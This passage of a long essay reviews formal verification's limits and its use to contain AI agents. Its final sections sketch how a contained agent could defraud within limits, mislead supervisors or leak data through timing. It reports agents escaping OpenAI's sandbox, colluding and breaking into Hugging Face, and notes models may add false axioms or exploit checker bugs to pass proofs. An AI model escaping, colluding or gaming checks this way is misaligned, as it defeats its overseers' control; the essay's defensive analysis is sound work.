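In HACMS, the builders assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, consider what happens if that assumption is false. A "stealthy attack" uses commands that are correctly formed and authenticated but dangerous in the circumstances. They describe three types:

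- Several flight settings can each be within their permitted range but make the aircraft unstable in combination.
- An aircraft can accept a command, such as releasing its parachute, at a time when its own documentation forbids it.
- Faulty handling of mission data can make an aircraft follow part of an old mission instead of the new one.

Earlier researchers had demonstrated such problems in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used autopilot programs that HACMS did not produce. Amorim and colleagues argue that a HACMS aircraft would be vulnerable too, but don't demonstrate an attack on one. Even a successful attack would not break seL4's isolation, because the command would arrive through a channel the designers intended.

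Their solution is to put a monitor between the radio and the autopilot. The monitor checks each command against rules about order, values and circumstances, and seL4 stops compromised network software from bypassing the monitor. As with the HACMS geofence, someone still has to write rules that cover the dangerous cases.

### Proofs that nobody checked

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi runs a company that audits cryptographic software and is in an open dispute with Cryspen, libcrux's developer, so his account calls for some caution. But he gives enough detail about several of the faults for others to check them.

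Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) describes a mistake in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard way to agree on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM takes a small whole number y, multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round in this way by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

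Decompress(y) = ⌊(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). Its author had apparently copied that number from the reverse operation, where it is correct because that operation divides by 3,329. When d = 1 and y = 0, the right answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for five values of d, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

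The code that people ran used the right formula, so any serious attempt to prove that it matched this specification would have failed and revealed the mistake. This contradicts Symbolic Software's claim that completed proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The mismatch went unnoticed because the project's build system accepted the relevant files without checking their proofs.

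Another file contained a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in a single bit. The project's documentation listed the file as verified, but the default settings skipped it too, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that turned the check on.

The day Symbolic Software published these findings, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He also wrote that every change to the library must be reverified before it is merged, which is hard to reconcile with those settings. These cases show that users can't rely on a project's "verified" label without finding out whether the checker ran. They don't show a proved property failing, because a proof that no machine has checked isn't formal verification.

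Proof tools can also fail when they run. Fonseca and colleagues found three bugs in IronFleet's verification tools, two of which could make them accept an incorrect program. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a study that found about one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it very unlikely that an honest developer would accidentally trigger one, prove something false as a result, and notice nothing wrong in the program's behaviour.

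A deliberate attempt to get a false proof accepted is more worrying than an accident. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean accepting a bogus proof of a true theorem because of a bug that affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. One defence is to check important proofs with a second program, which should catch many such errors unless it has the same bug. Lean (2026) lists several independent implementations of its kernel (the small part that checks proofs) in different programming languages.

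### How hard has anyone looked?

People may have found so few faults in proved code because they expected none and looked elsewhere. Fonseca and colleagues' work is partial evidence against this, since they spent months searching specifically for protocol bugs. Researchers also have a reason to look, because finding a fault in proved code would make their reputation. But a few researchers reading code for months is a small effort compared with the searches AI systems can now do.

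In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attacks. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that the model found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, both of which reviewers and fuzzers had missed. If flaws in such well-known software can survive that long, six weeks without a successful attack on a quadcopter is weaker evidence of security than it seemed in 2017.

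Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's totals from scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects with its model Claude Mythos. The model reported 23,019 issues and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed more than 90 per cent, but that left over 70 per cent of the serious reports, and most of the others, unconfirmed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that nobody outside Anthropic has replicated the company's test of how well the model writes attacks.

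None of these accounts mentions seL4 or CompCert, so it is unclear whether anyone has used Mythos or a similar system to look for faults in either. A search that found nothing might have gone unpublished, but neither can be counted as having passed such a test.

The closest available test involves lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) gave a Claude agent the code and testing tools for a weekend, with the theorems and documentation removed so that signs of verification wouldn't lead the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million executions in total, and found no memory errors in the proved code.

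The agent did find two faults elsewhere. lean-zip's unverified archive parser could run out of memory and crash because it used a size stated in the file without checking it. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the result could wrap round to a small number, just as in `clear`. Proofs about Lean programs depend on the runtime working correctly, so this mistake could affect many verified programs.

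The clean result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of the proof than it might seem. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. A pair of functions that did nothing to their input would satisfy that theorem, although the project has other proofs about the compression format. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's compressor didn't produce, which are what an attacker would send. The agent's tools mainly checked for memory errors and crashes, which Lean prevents in ordinary code even without proofs. They would not detect a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes.

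Removing the theorems also made the test less realistic. An attacker would have the proofs and could use them to find the parts of the program they don't cover.

A clean result from Mythos would not by itself prove the value of verification either. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, reports that the model found just one vulnerability in it. Nobody has formally verified curl, but its developers have tested it heavily for many years. As with the HACMS trials, showing what a proof adds would require running the same attack on a comparable unverified kernel.

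### If attackers move to the edge

The table sorts the main cases by cause. "In practice" refers to the running system rather than the mathematical model.

| Case | Cause | Did a proved property fail in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi and Chapar: network, disk and recovery code | Code outside the proof | Yes, in some cases |
| Verdi: proved function runs out of stack memory | False assumption | The server crashed, but the proof didn't cover memory use |
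| CompCert: expanding and printing assembly | Code outside the proof | Yes, in the final executable |
| seL4: virtual-machine crashes | Code outside the proof | No, these versions had no such proof |
| seL4: cache operations on Armv7 | Probably a false assumption about hardware | Possibly |
| Spectre and timing leaks | False assumption about hardware | No, the theorems leave out time |
| IronFleet: duplicate requests | Incomplete specification | No |
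| Stealthy attacks on drones | Incomplete specification | No, isolation would hold |
| libcrux: ML-KEM specification and lemma | Wrong specification and unchecked proofs | No, nobody had completed the proof |
| lean-zip: archive parser | Code outside the proof | No |
| lean-zip: Lean's runtime | False assumption | Memory safety failed, but outside the proved code |
| Lean: bogus proof accepted | Error in the proof tools | No known case in verified software |

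A sceptic can read this table as a list of ways in which verification failed to help. If the proved part is too hard to break, attackers will target the parser, the runtime or the specification instead, and the victim is no better off. Monniaux and Boulmé themselves warn that users may have to trust more of CompCert than they would naively expect.

The code at the edge of a proof is usually much smaller than the whole program, so people can test it more thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. They then built a test kit that skipped the proved code and still detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

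Users who know what a proof covers can also avoid the unproved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes control software for nuclear plants that uses CompCert but none of its unproved extensions. The seL4 project likewise lists the proof status of its features for each release.

Developers can also extend proofs to cover more of the software. By July 2026, seL4's mixed-criticality version had a complete correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V, and work on this and a similar proof for 64-bit Arm had uncovered several of the problems fixed in that month's release. But this reply depends on an accurate account of what has been verified. libcrux's documentation misstated this, and Rockwell Collins claimed a proof for the helicopter's kernel that wasn't finished.

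Designers of an unverified system could also keep its critical part small and simple, but small size alone does not seem to be enough to prevent critical vulnerabilities. Heiser's 2026 article *seL4* cites such vulnerabilities in systems based on three commercial microkernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

Fonseca and colleagues make a similar comparison for distributed systems. They found many protocol bugs in the records of mature unverified systems and none in the three verified ones. This is encouraging, but the unverified systems had far more users to report bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argues that the fair comparison is with software checked by other methods, to see which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. These cases don't show which method that is, because nobody spent the same amount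 on testing and reviewing a comparable program.

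## What proof costs, and proofs written by language models

Whether proof is a better choice than testing depends partly on how much work it takes, and until recently it took people with rare skills years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the seL4 proof at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. The proof covers about 7,500 lines of C, so each line of code needed about 27 lines of proof.

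According to the original *seL4* paper, about nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of the kernel itself. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The team expected the proof for another kernel of the same kind to take about six person-years. Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 per cent of those lines and the correctness proof 76 per cent.

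| Project | Code covered | Person-years | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, including reusable tools | 7,500 lines of C | 20 | 2.7 |
| seL4, kernel proof only | 7,500 lines of C | 11 | 1.5 |
| seL4, estimate for a similar kernel | 7,500 lines of C | 6 | 0.8 |
| CompCert in 2009 | about 5,900 lines of Coq | 3 | 0.5 |

CompCert appears to have taken less effort partly because a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C, and because Leroy didn't have to reason about pointers in the compiler's own code.

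At 1.5 person-years per thousand lines, a program of a million lines would take 1,500 person-years. That estimate is probably too low, because every operation in the kernel has to preserve every invariant. A program with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to check. Many of these are trivial, but identifying the trivial ones also takes work.

### Changing the code

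A proof applies to particular code, so a developer who changes the code has to repair the proof. The *seL4* paper shows how much the work this takes can vary. Adding a system call that combined a few existing ones took a day to design and implement and less than a person-week to verify. Adding reply capabilities, single-use tokens for answering a message, changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. The kernel now created and deleted capabilities in new places, which broke some of the old invariants, so the team had to find new ones and prove them for the whole kernel.

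Developers of a verified program save the time they would otherwise spend fixing ordinary coding bugs. But most software changes every week, and a team that needs months to repair its proof will tend to stop changing the program or stop maintaining the proof.

### Proving less

HACMS avoided most of this effort by leaving most of the software unproved. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how engineers can convert an existing system in steps. They first move all the old software into a virtual machine on seL4, as Boeing did in Phase 1. They then split it among several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and finally rewrite the parts that matter most as small separate components. Each split takes engineering time and slows communication, so they stop when further isolation isn't worth it.

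The network component shows how this saves work. It is ordinary C code, including existing libraries, and nobody proved it correct. An attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets, but the component that checks and decrypts commands should reject them. The rule that only authorised commands reach the flight computer therefore depends on the kernel, the configuration and the decryption component, but not on the network code.

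The article claims that developers can now build such systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. This comparison presumably leaves out the cost of the kernel's proof, which is fair for anyone who uses a version with a finished proof. The method works when a security property follows from which components can communicate. The article acknowledges that the returns diminish when the property depends on the behaviour of many trusted components, or very large ones. Those components would need their own proofs.

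### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. The proofs total 180 million lines, which is about 900 times as many as in the seL4 proof and nearly 1.5 million per library.

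RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software"), which relies on another outlet's account, reports that Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then proved that 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, would not fail under stated conditions, and Rocq checked the proofs.

A fuzz test for `clear` would take some bytes from the fuzzer, read them as a start and a length, and call the function. Each run tries one pair. If T(x) stands for running the test on input x, the corresponding theorem has this form:

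for every input x that meets the conditions, T(x) does not fail.

This is a clever way to choose what to prove. The libraries' developers and testers had already chosen which functions to test, so Claude had less freedom to pick an easy goal. But the proofs also have the same gaps as the tests. With about two entry points per library, they may leave out many functions that applications use, just as Csmith could not find bugs in features of C that it never generated.

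The proofs cover machine code for RISC-V processors, so they don't rely on a compiler being correct, but most people run these libraries on Intel-type or Arm processors. A bug in the C source will usually affect every version, but a proof that one executable is safe doesn't show that another is, because a different compiler may treat undefined behaviour differently, as in Regehr's empty function.

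RBC-Ukraine reports that the work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, including:

- a counter in a decompressor that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted range;
- a fault in an image decoder that required about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory;
- an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to open files;
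- a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser;
- a logic error that let someone get round a restriction on loading files.

Fuzzers are poorly suited to finding bugs like the one in the image decoder, because they usually favour small inputs, which run faster, and limit how much memory a test may use. A proof covers large inputs too, unless its stated conditions exclude them.

Claude also fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. If it can do this reliably, it could remove much of the maintenance work that seL4's developers faced. But users are protected only once they install a corrected version, and if a maintainer chooses a different patch, Claude's proof doesn't cover it.

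According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic acknowledges that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in that proof. So far the method handles only single-threaded, statically linked programs (with all their library code built in) that run in a model of Linux. It therefore doesn't cover races between threads. A proved program could also still fail if the real Linux kernel behaves differently from the model.

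The company also expects better models and reused proofs to reduce the cost considerably, which suggests the cost is still significant. The number of lines in a proof is a poor measure of it, since a model can produce long proofs that no person has to read.

Anthropic was reporting on its own model, and Theorem's business depends on this kind of work succeeding. Nobody outside the two organisations seems to have published an assessment of the study. Outsiders who had the proofs and executables could recheck the proofs in Rocq without trusting Claude. Checking the 239 specifications and the models of RISC-V and Linux would take them much longer.

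### Safe is not the same as correct

*Memory safety*, which was also the goal for the Ivory code in HACMS, means that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It is a much weaker goal than functional correctness.

The proofs for the 123 libraries seem mostly to show memory safety and the absence of crashes. Some may prove more, because a fuzz test can include its own checks, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. But proving full functional correctness would require a specification of each library's correct output, which fuzz tests rarely contain. The new proofs therefore show less about each program's functional correctness than the older proofs showed about that of seL4 and CompCert.

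Memory safety is still well worth having, and a proof of it would have caught Heartbleed. A proof only that the program never crashes might not have, because a program can often read past a buffer without crashing. Claude found an out-of-bounds read, which suggests that at least some of its specifications ruled out more than crashes.

A separate experiment shows how much harder it is to find bugs when nobody has written down what the code should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule about what it should do, from the database SQLite and three libraries for images and compression. Claude Mythos 5 tried to argue informally that the code was correct and looked for a place where the argument failed. It rediscovered eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rule from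 the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule.

Some of this difference is probably due to the hint, since a rule chosen because a bug breaks it also points towards the bug. The newer models could also recall many of the older bugs from training, but that would have helped in both conditions. The result still suggests that a model that reasons well about code can miss a bug because it has misunderstood what the code is for.

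### Why nobody has to trust the prover

Language models can be used to write proofs, even though they make mistakes and sometimes invent things, because finding a proof is much harder than checking one. The proof assistant checks every step, regardless of where the proof came from.

CompCert's register allocation already combined unproved code with a small proved checker, and a language model can take the role of the unproved code. If the checker is sound, the model's mistakes waste time but don't get a false theorem accepted. Automatic checking also helps developers train models, because they can reward accepted proofs without paying a mathematician to read each attempt.

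Some results suggest large savings in human work. Theorem reports translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean with about two person-days of work, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. The speed-up of about 350 times depends on that estimate, and a textbook is much tidier than a kernel.

Managing a long proof is a separate problem from proving its individual steps. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed an expert to guide the whole project. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Claude later wrote a Lean proof of the theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. According to Anthropic, some early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively.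 The agents succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared graph of theorem statements, which they used to decide what to prove next.

### A theorem about nothing

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its statement, but it has no way to judge whether the statement is worth proving. Here is a specification in Lean that is supposed to say that `clear` stays inside its buffer:

```lean
theorem clear_stays_inside (start length : Nat)
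    (fits  : start + length ≤ 1000)
    (valid : start > 1000) :
    lastByteWritten start length < 1000 := by
  omega
```

The lines labelled `fits` and `valid` are conditions, and `lastByteWritten` is the highest position the function writes to. The author meant to write `start ≤ 1000` in the second condition but typed the wrong sign. No start and length can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is true of every function, including the faulty version of `clear`. Lean's arithmetic procedure, `omega`, uses this contradiction to complete the proof immediately.

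A reader would spot this in a five-line example but might miss it in a thousand-line specification. One safeguard is to require an example that meets all the conditions. For the 123 libraries, testers could check that inputs saved from earlier fuzzing satisfy the conditions of the matching theorem. Another safeguard is to break the program deliberately and see whether the proof still passes, as Fonseca and colleagues did when they disabled IronFleet's duplicate filter.

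Both safeguards can miss a specification that is merely too weak, like the rule for `clear` that a function doing nothing would satisfy.

### Extra axioms and faulty checkers

An axiom is a statement that a proof assistant accepts without proof. A model that couldn't prove `clear` safe might add an axiom that sums of 32-bit numbers never wrap. That axiom is false, and once a false axiom contradicts other facts, the model can use the contradiction to prove any statement. The model may have learned that adding an assumption makes the error message go away, without intending to deceive anyone.

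Proof assistants can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so this is fairly easy to detect if somebody checks. The model could also weaken the theorem's statement to one it can prove. *Updates* (2026), a blog post about Lean projects, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because it compiles. Its author keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory and uses SafeVerify and Comparator to check the finished proofs against them.

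The Fermat project had a similar check. Mereja reports that Lean checked the proof against its standard axioms and that a comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Comparing statements is easier for a famous theorem than for most software, because mathematicians agreed on what Fermat's claim means long before Claude proved it, while most open-source libraries have no agreed statement to compare against.

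The checker itself can be wrong. Mereja mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that in summer 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. Monniaux and Boulmé may be right that an honest developer is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a model that makes millions of attempts and stops when one passes could exploit a bug without anyone having planned it.

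Mathematicians took stronger precautions with a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, released in November 2026. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the mathematicians ran several independent checkers, two of which had been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checkers on an inert export, a copy of the proof without the original source files, so that malicious code in those files could not interfere. Developers of critical software could take the same precautions.

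### From the theorem to the running program

Even a thoroughly checked proof doesn't help if its theorem describes something other than the program people run. Category Labs used AI help to write Rocq proofs about a blockchain client, a program that processes transactions and tracks account balances. It first proved that a mathematical model of the balance checks had the intended property, then proved that the C++ function matched the model. seL4's refinement proofs take the same general approach on a much larger scale. The proof work began before the code existed, and within a few weeks it had exposed a bug in the design.

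zkSecurity describes a way to make this gap smaller. Its AI agents write RISC-V assembly directly and prove it correct in Lean, with no C or Rust in between. The method is old, but writing the proofs by hand had seemed like too much work. Few people would want to maintain a large program in assembly, so it probably suits small, critical routines best.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean description of the protocol and its running code all agree. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

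### Who writes the specification?

If people must write every specification, that will limit how much software can be verified, even if proofs become easy to produce. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested whether Claude Code could write specifications for CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean. They judged its specifications arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems. For 81.3 per cent, the specification also passed the benchmark's test, which compares it with a reference version.

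A specification that fails the comparison isn't necessarily wrong, since a problem described in English can have more than one reasonable reading. This ambiguity is also a problem for real software, where the readings may differ on the case an attacker will try. CLEVER also supplies a description of each task and a reference answer, which the maintainers of an old library may not have.

When the same model writes the code, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding can appear in all three, and the checker will accept the result. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* came close to this. Claude generated the theorem statements and main definitions for a cryptographic protocol, then wrote the proofs largely on its own, using a published paper as a reference. The checker rejected wrong proofs, but people still had to audit the statements, which can run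 to a thousand lines of Lean. Auditing them takes far less reading than the proofs would, but it can be slow even for an expert, as Pierce found with seL4.

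## Verified software as a barrier around an AI system

HACMS gave attackers full control of one Linux system and relied on a small amount of other software to limit what they could do with it. The same arrangement could contain an AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools for actions such as running programs or sending messages. Developers would assume that the agent is hostile and let it do anything inside its own compartment, while a small verified core would control what gets out.

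| HACMS aircraft | AI system |
|---|---|
| Camera partition running Linux | Compartment for the agent and its tools |
| Red team with root access | Model that may try anything |
| Data about objects in the picture | Requests in a fixed format |
| Component that checks the camera's data | Gateway that checks each request |
| Component that holds the encryption keys | Gateway, which also holds passwords and payment keys |
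| Flight controls | Bank accounts, company files, the internet |

According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the component that managed the helicopter's mission checked the camera's data before using it. The software that ran the camera's virtual machine was also inside the partition, so a flaw in it could crash the camera system but not let the attacker out of the partition.

The model would probably have to run outside the compartment, because large models need many graphics processors, which seL4's proofs don't cover. A practical design would put the agent's tools in the compartment and send them the model's output as text. The servers running the model would need their own barrier, because they hold its weights, the numbers someone would need to copy it.

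### A refund agent behind a gateway

Suppose a shop uses an agent to deal with complaints. The agent runs in one component and the gateway in another, and a single endpoint connects them. The gateway accepts three kinds of request:

```
ReadOrder(order)
Refund(order, pence)
Note(text)
```

A note sends up to 500 characters to a human supervisor. The gateway drops any message that doesn't fit one of these forms. It alone holds the key for making payments, so the agent can neither pay anyone directly nor reveal the key. It makes a refund only if all three of these conditions are true:

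- pence ≤ 5,000
- pence ≤ paid(order) − refunded(order)
- pence ≤ 100,000 − today

Here "today" is the total the gateway has refunded so far that day. No refund can exceed £50, no customer can get back more than they paid, and the shop can't lose more than £1,000 a day. The conditions subtract instead of adding for the same reason that the sound version of `clear` does.

The property to prove is that, for every sequence of messages, every payment the gateway makes obeys the three limits. The proof uses the invariant that refunded(order) is never more than paid(order) and today is never more than 100,000. This is true when the system starts. If the gateway rejects a message, nothing changes. If it pays out an amount x, then x was at most paid(order) − refunded(order), so the new total, refunded(order) + x, is still at most paid(order). The same argument works for the daily limit. The proof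 doesn't depend on what the agent wants or how clever it is.

The messages in this property are raw bytes, so the proof has to include the code that reads them, which a hostile agent would probably attack first. The other half of the argument, that the agent can change the shop's systems only by sending messages to the gateway, comes from the kernel's integrity and authority confinement theorems.

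Even with both halves, the shop has several things to worry about:

- The agent can misuse an action it is allowed to take. It could refund £50 to each of 20 accomplices every day without breaking a limit.
- It can mislead the supervisor. A note might claim that the payment company requires a higher daily limit, and the gateway checks only how long the note is.
- The limits may be wrong. If someone types 50,000 instead of 5,000, the proof still succeeds, and the gateway allows refunds of £500.
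- Permitted requests can carry secrets. The amount of a refund can encode about 12 bits of information for whoever receives it.
- The agent may be able to signal through timing or the processor's cache, or learn about other components that way.
- A hardware fault could change a limit in the gateway's memory.

Misused refunds cost at most £1,000 a day, and the shop can decide in advance whether it can afford that. The harm from the agent's notes has no such bound, because a supervisor misled by one could take any action the role allows. It is safest to treat the supervisor like any other unproved component that receives messages from the agent. The shop could, for example, require a second person who never reads the agent's notes to approve any change to the limits.

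### A proof about an agent framework

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, May 2026) presents a proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a very small agentic framework. Such frameworks are the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. Moon and Varshney know of no earlier deductive verification of an agentic framework.

They represent the AI in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. The verifier must therefore account for every possible action at every step. This is called *havoc* semantics.

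At each step, the AI issues an action a while the system is in state s. The framework produces an event e, such as reading a file, and the state becomes s′. If the framework rejects the action, e is an event with no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) defines which steps are acceptable. Moon and Varshney use an abstract model M and a more detailed model I of how the framework operates. Their main theorem has two conditions:

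1. Every step M takes satisfies M's policy, whatever actions the AI issues.
2. I refines M. Their starting states are related, and every step of I has a matching step of M with the same action, a related event and a related final state. If the step of M satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

The conclusion is that

Π_I(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) is true for every step i of every run of I.

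The proof takes any run of I and builds the matching run of M from the same actions. The first condition covers every sequence of actions, so each step of M's run satisfies its policy. The second condition extends that result to I. The theorem is fairly simple, and most of the work is showing that a particular framework meets its conditions.

PocketFlow's verified interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

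Claude models wrote the formal descriptions and the proofs. They wrote the safety property in a step without access to the framework's code, so that the property wouldn't just describe what the code already did. Three automatic checks then required the specification to parse and the proof to fail both when its central invariant was almost empty and when it contained a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney ran this process on two agents, once with and once without access to the code when writing the property. In all four runs, every path passed the checks and Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. That is very little time compared with the person-years that went into seL4, but PocketFlow is a far smaller program.

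One of those successes did not restrict which documents the agent could read. The second agent retrieves documents from an approved list, but the template for the safety property mentioned only files and tools. Without access to the code, Claude treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools still restricted something. With access, it left the list of approved tools empty because the agent made no tool calls. The rule that every tool call must be on that list was then true only because there were no tool calls, yet all three checks passed. The Lean theorem whose conditions no input could satisfy had the same problem, and Moon and Varshney recommend a further check that each rule applies to something that can happen.

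The rule about files may have a gap too. The excerpt in the paper requires each path to start with the name of the chosen folder. Taken literally, that rule would allow `/work/../secrets` when the chosen folder is `/work`, even though the path leads outside it. The paper doesn't specify whether other code resolves such paths first. If none does, the agent could read a forbidden file without violating the theorem.

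Moon and Varshney also acknowledge that the theorem applies to their model of the framework, not to the running Python. They trust Dafny's compiler to translate the verified code into Python correctly. When they tested the result with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only the permitted ones. They also trust the code that turns the AI's raw output into an action, rather than verifying it. This is a serious omission for a barrier against a hostile AI, because many of the faults in verified distributed systems were in interface code.

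Finally, the guarantee for a deployed agent assumes *effect exclusivity*, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. Python doesn't enforce this, since any code in the same process can usually open a file directly. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. But they note that common sandboxes are not formally verified, and cite a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

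### Could seL4 supply the isolation?

seL4's proofs address almost exactly what Moon and Varshney assume. Their proof limits what comes through the gateway, and the kernel's proofs limit the ways round it. But nobody can yet simply join two such proofs together. Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes a long-standing gap between the kernel's proofs and what a proof about an ordinary program on top of it would need.

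The kernel has become more suitable for this use. An agent that runs programs will usually need a Linux virtual machine, and until recently no version of seL4 that supports virtual machines had complete security proofs. In the seL4 Summit abstracts (2026), Proofcraft's Ryan Barry reports extending the proofs to 64-bit Arm, including the virtual processors that guest systems use.

Timing leaks are still a problem. Sison's group has built mechanisms for one component to send data to another without timing effects carrying information back, but it has not yet verified that they work. The group's proof of protection against timing leaks also depends entirely on a new contract with the hardware, so it would apply only to chips that meet that contract.

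Most seL4 systems have a fixed set of components, but an AI company may start and stop thousands of agents in a day. Carrels, an early prototype described in the seL4 Summit abstracts, creates and destroys isolated containers while the system runs. So far its developers promise only preliminary performance results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents escaped their restrictions during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

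OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could install software packages through an internal service, which could reach the internet to download them. Most of what went wrong involved that service.

| What happened | Kind of fault | Would a proof of isolation have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sent each other messages through the package service | Permitted channel | Not if the policy allowed them to share the service |
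| Agents reached the internet through the package service | Unknown flaws in software they were allowed to contact | No |
| Until early July, many workloads shared the same credentials | Configuration | No |
| Agents gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox | Failure of isolation | Yes, if it covered that configuration |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's systems | Exposed credentials and flaws in another company's software | No, this was outside the barrier |

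METR reports that the agents could leave messages for one another without breaking anything, using only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, and that the service's makers had not designed it to keep users apart. Agents could see traces of one another's installations even before they began communicating on purpose. If OpenAI had run every agent on seL4 and connected them all to this service, the kernel would have enforced a configuration that permitted the connections the agents used.

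The agents' route to the internet resembles the earlier example of a hostile sender. They exploited the package service and gained its internet access. The integrity theorem could have held throughout the attack.

The analysis that accompanies such a proof might have helped more than the theorem. HACMS's builders checked which components a message could pass through before reaching the motors. A similar check here, treating every unproved component as hostile, would have found a path from the agents to the internet and another between the agents. OpenAI could then have put a read-only copy of approved packages in each compartment and removed the shared service. The fix is easier to see in hindsight, and it would have limited the agents to packages that someone had chosen in advance.

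OpenAI says in its technical report that its controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its repairs include virtual machines for risky workloads, two independent layers of network isolation, and tighter restrictions on supporting services. It also plans to have its own models regularly attack these defences, which could find configuration mistakes that a kernel proof would miss.

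The account of the technical causes comes mostly from OpenAI, which had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behaviour. They did not set out to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

### Narrow channels and useful agents

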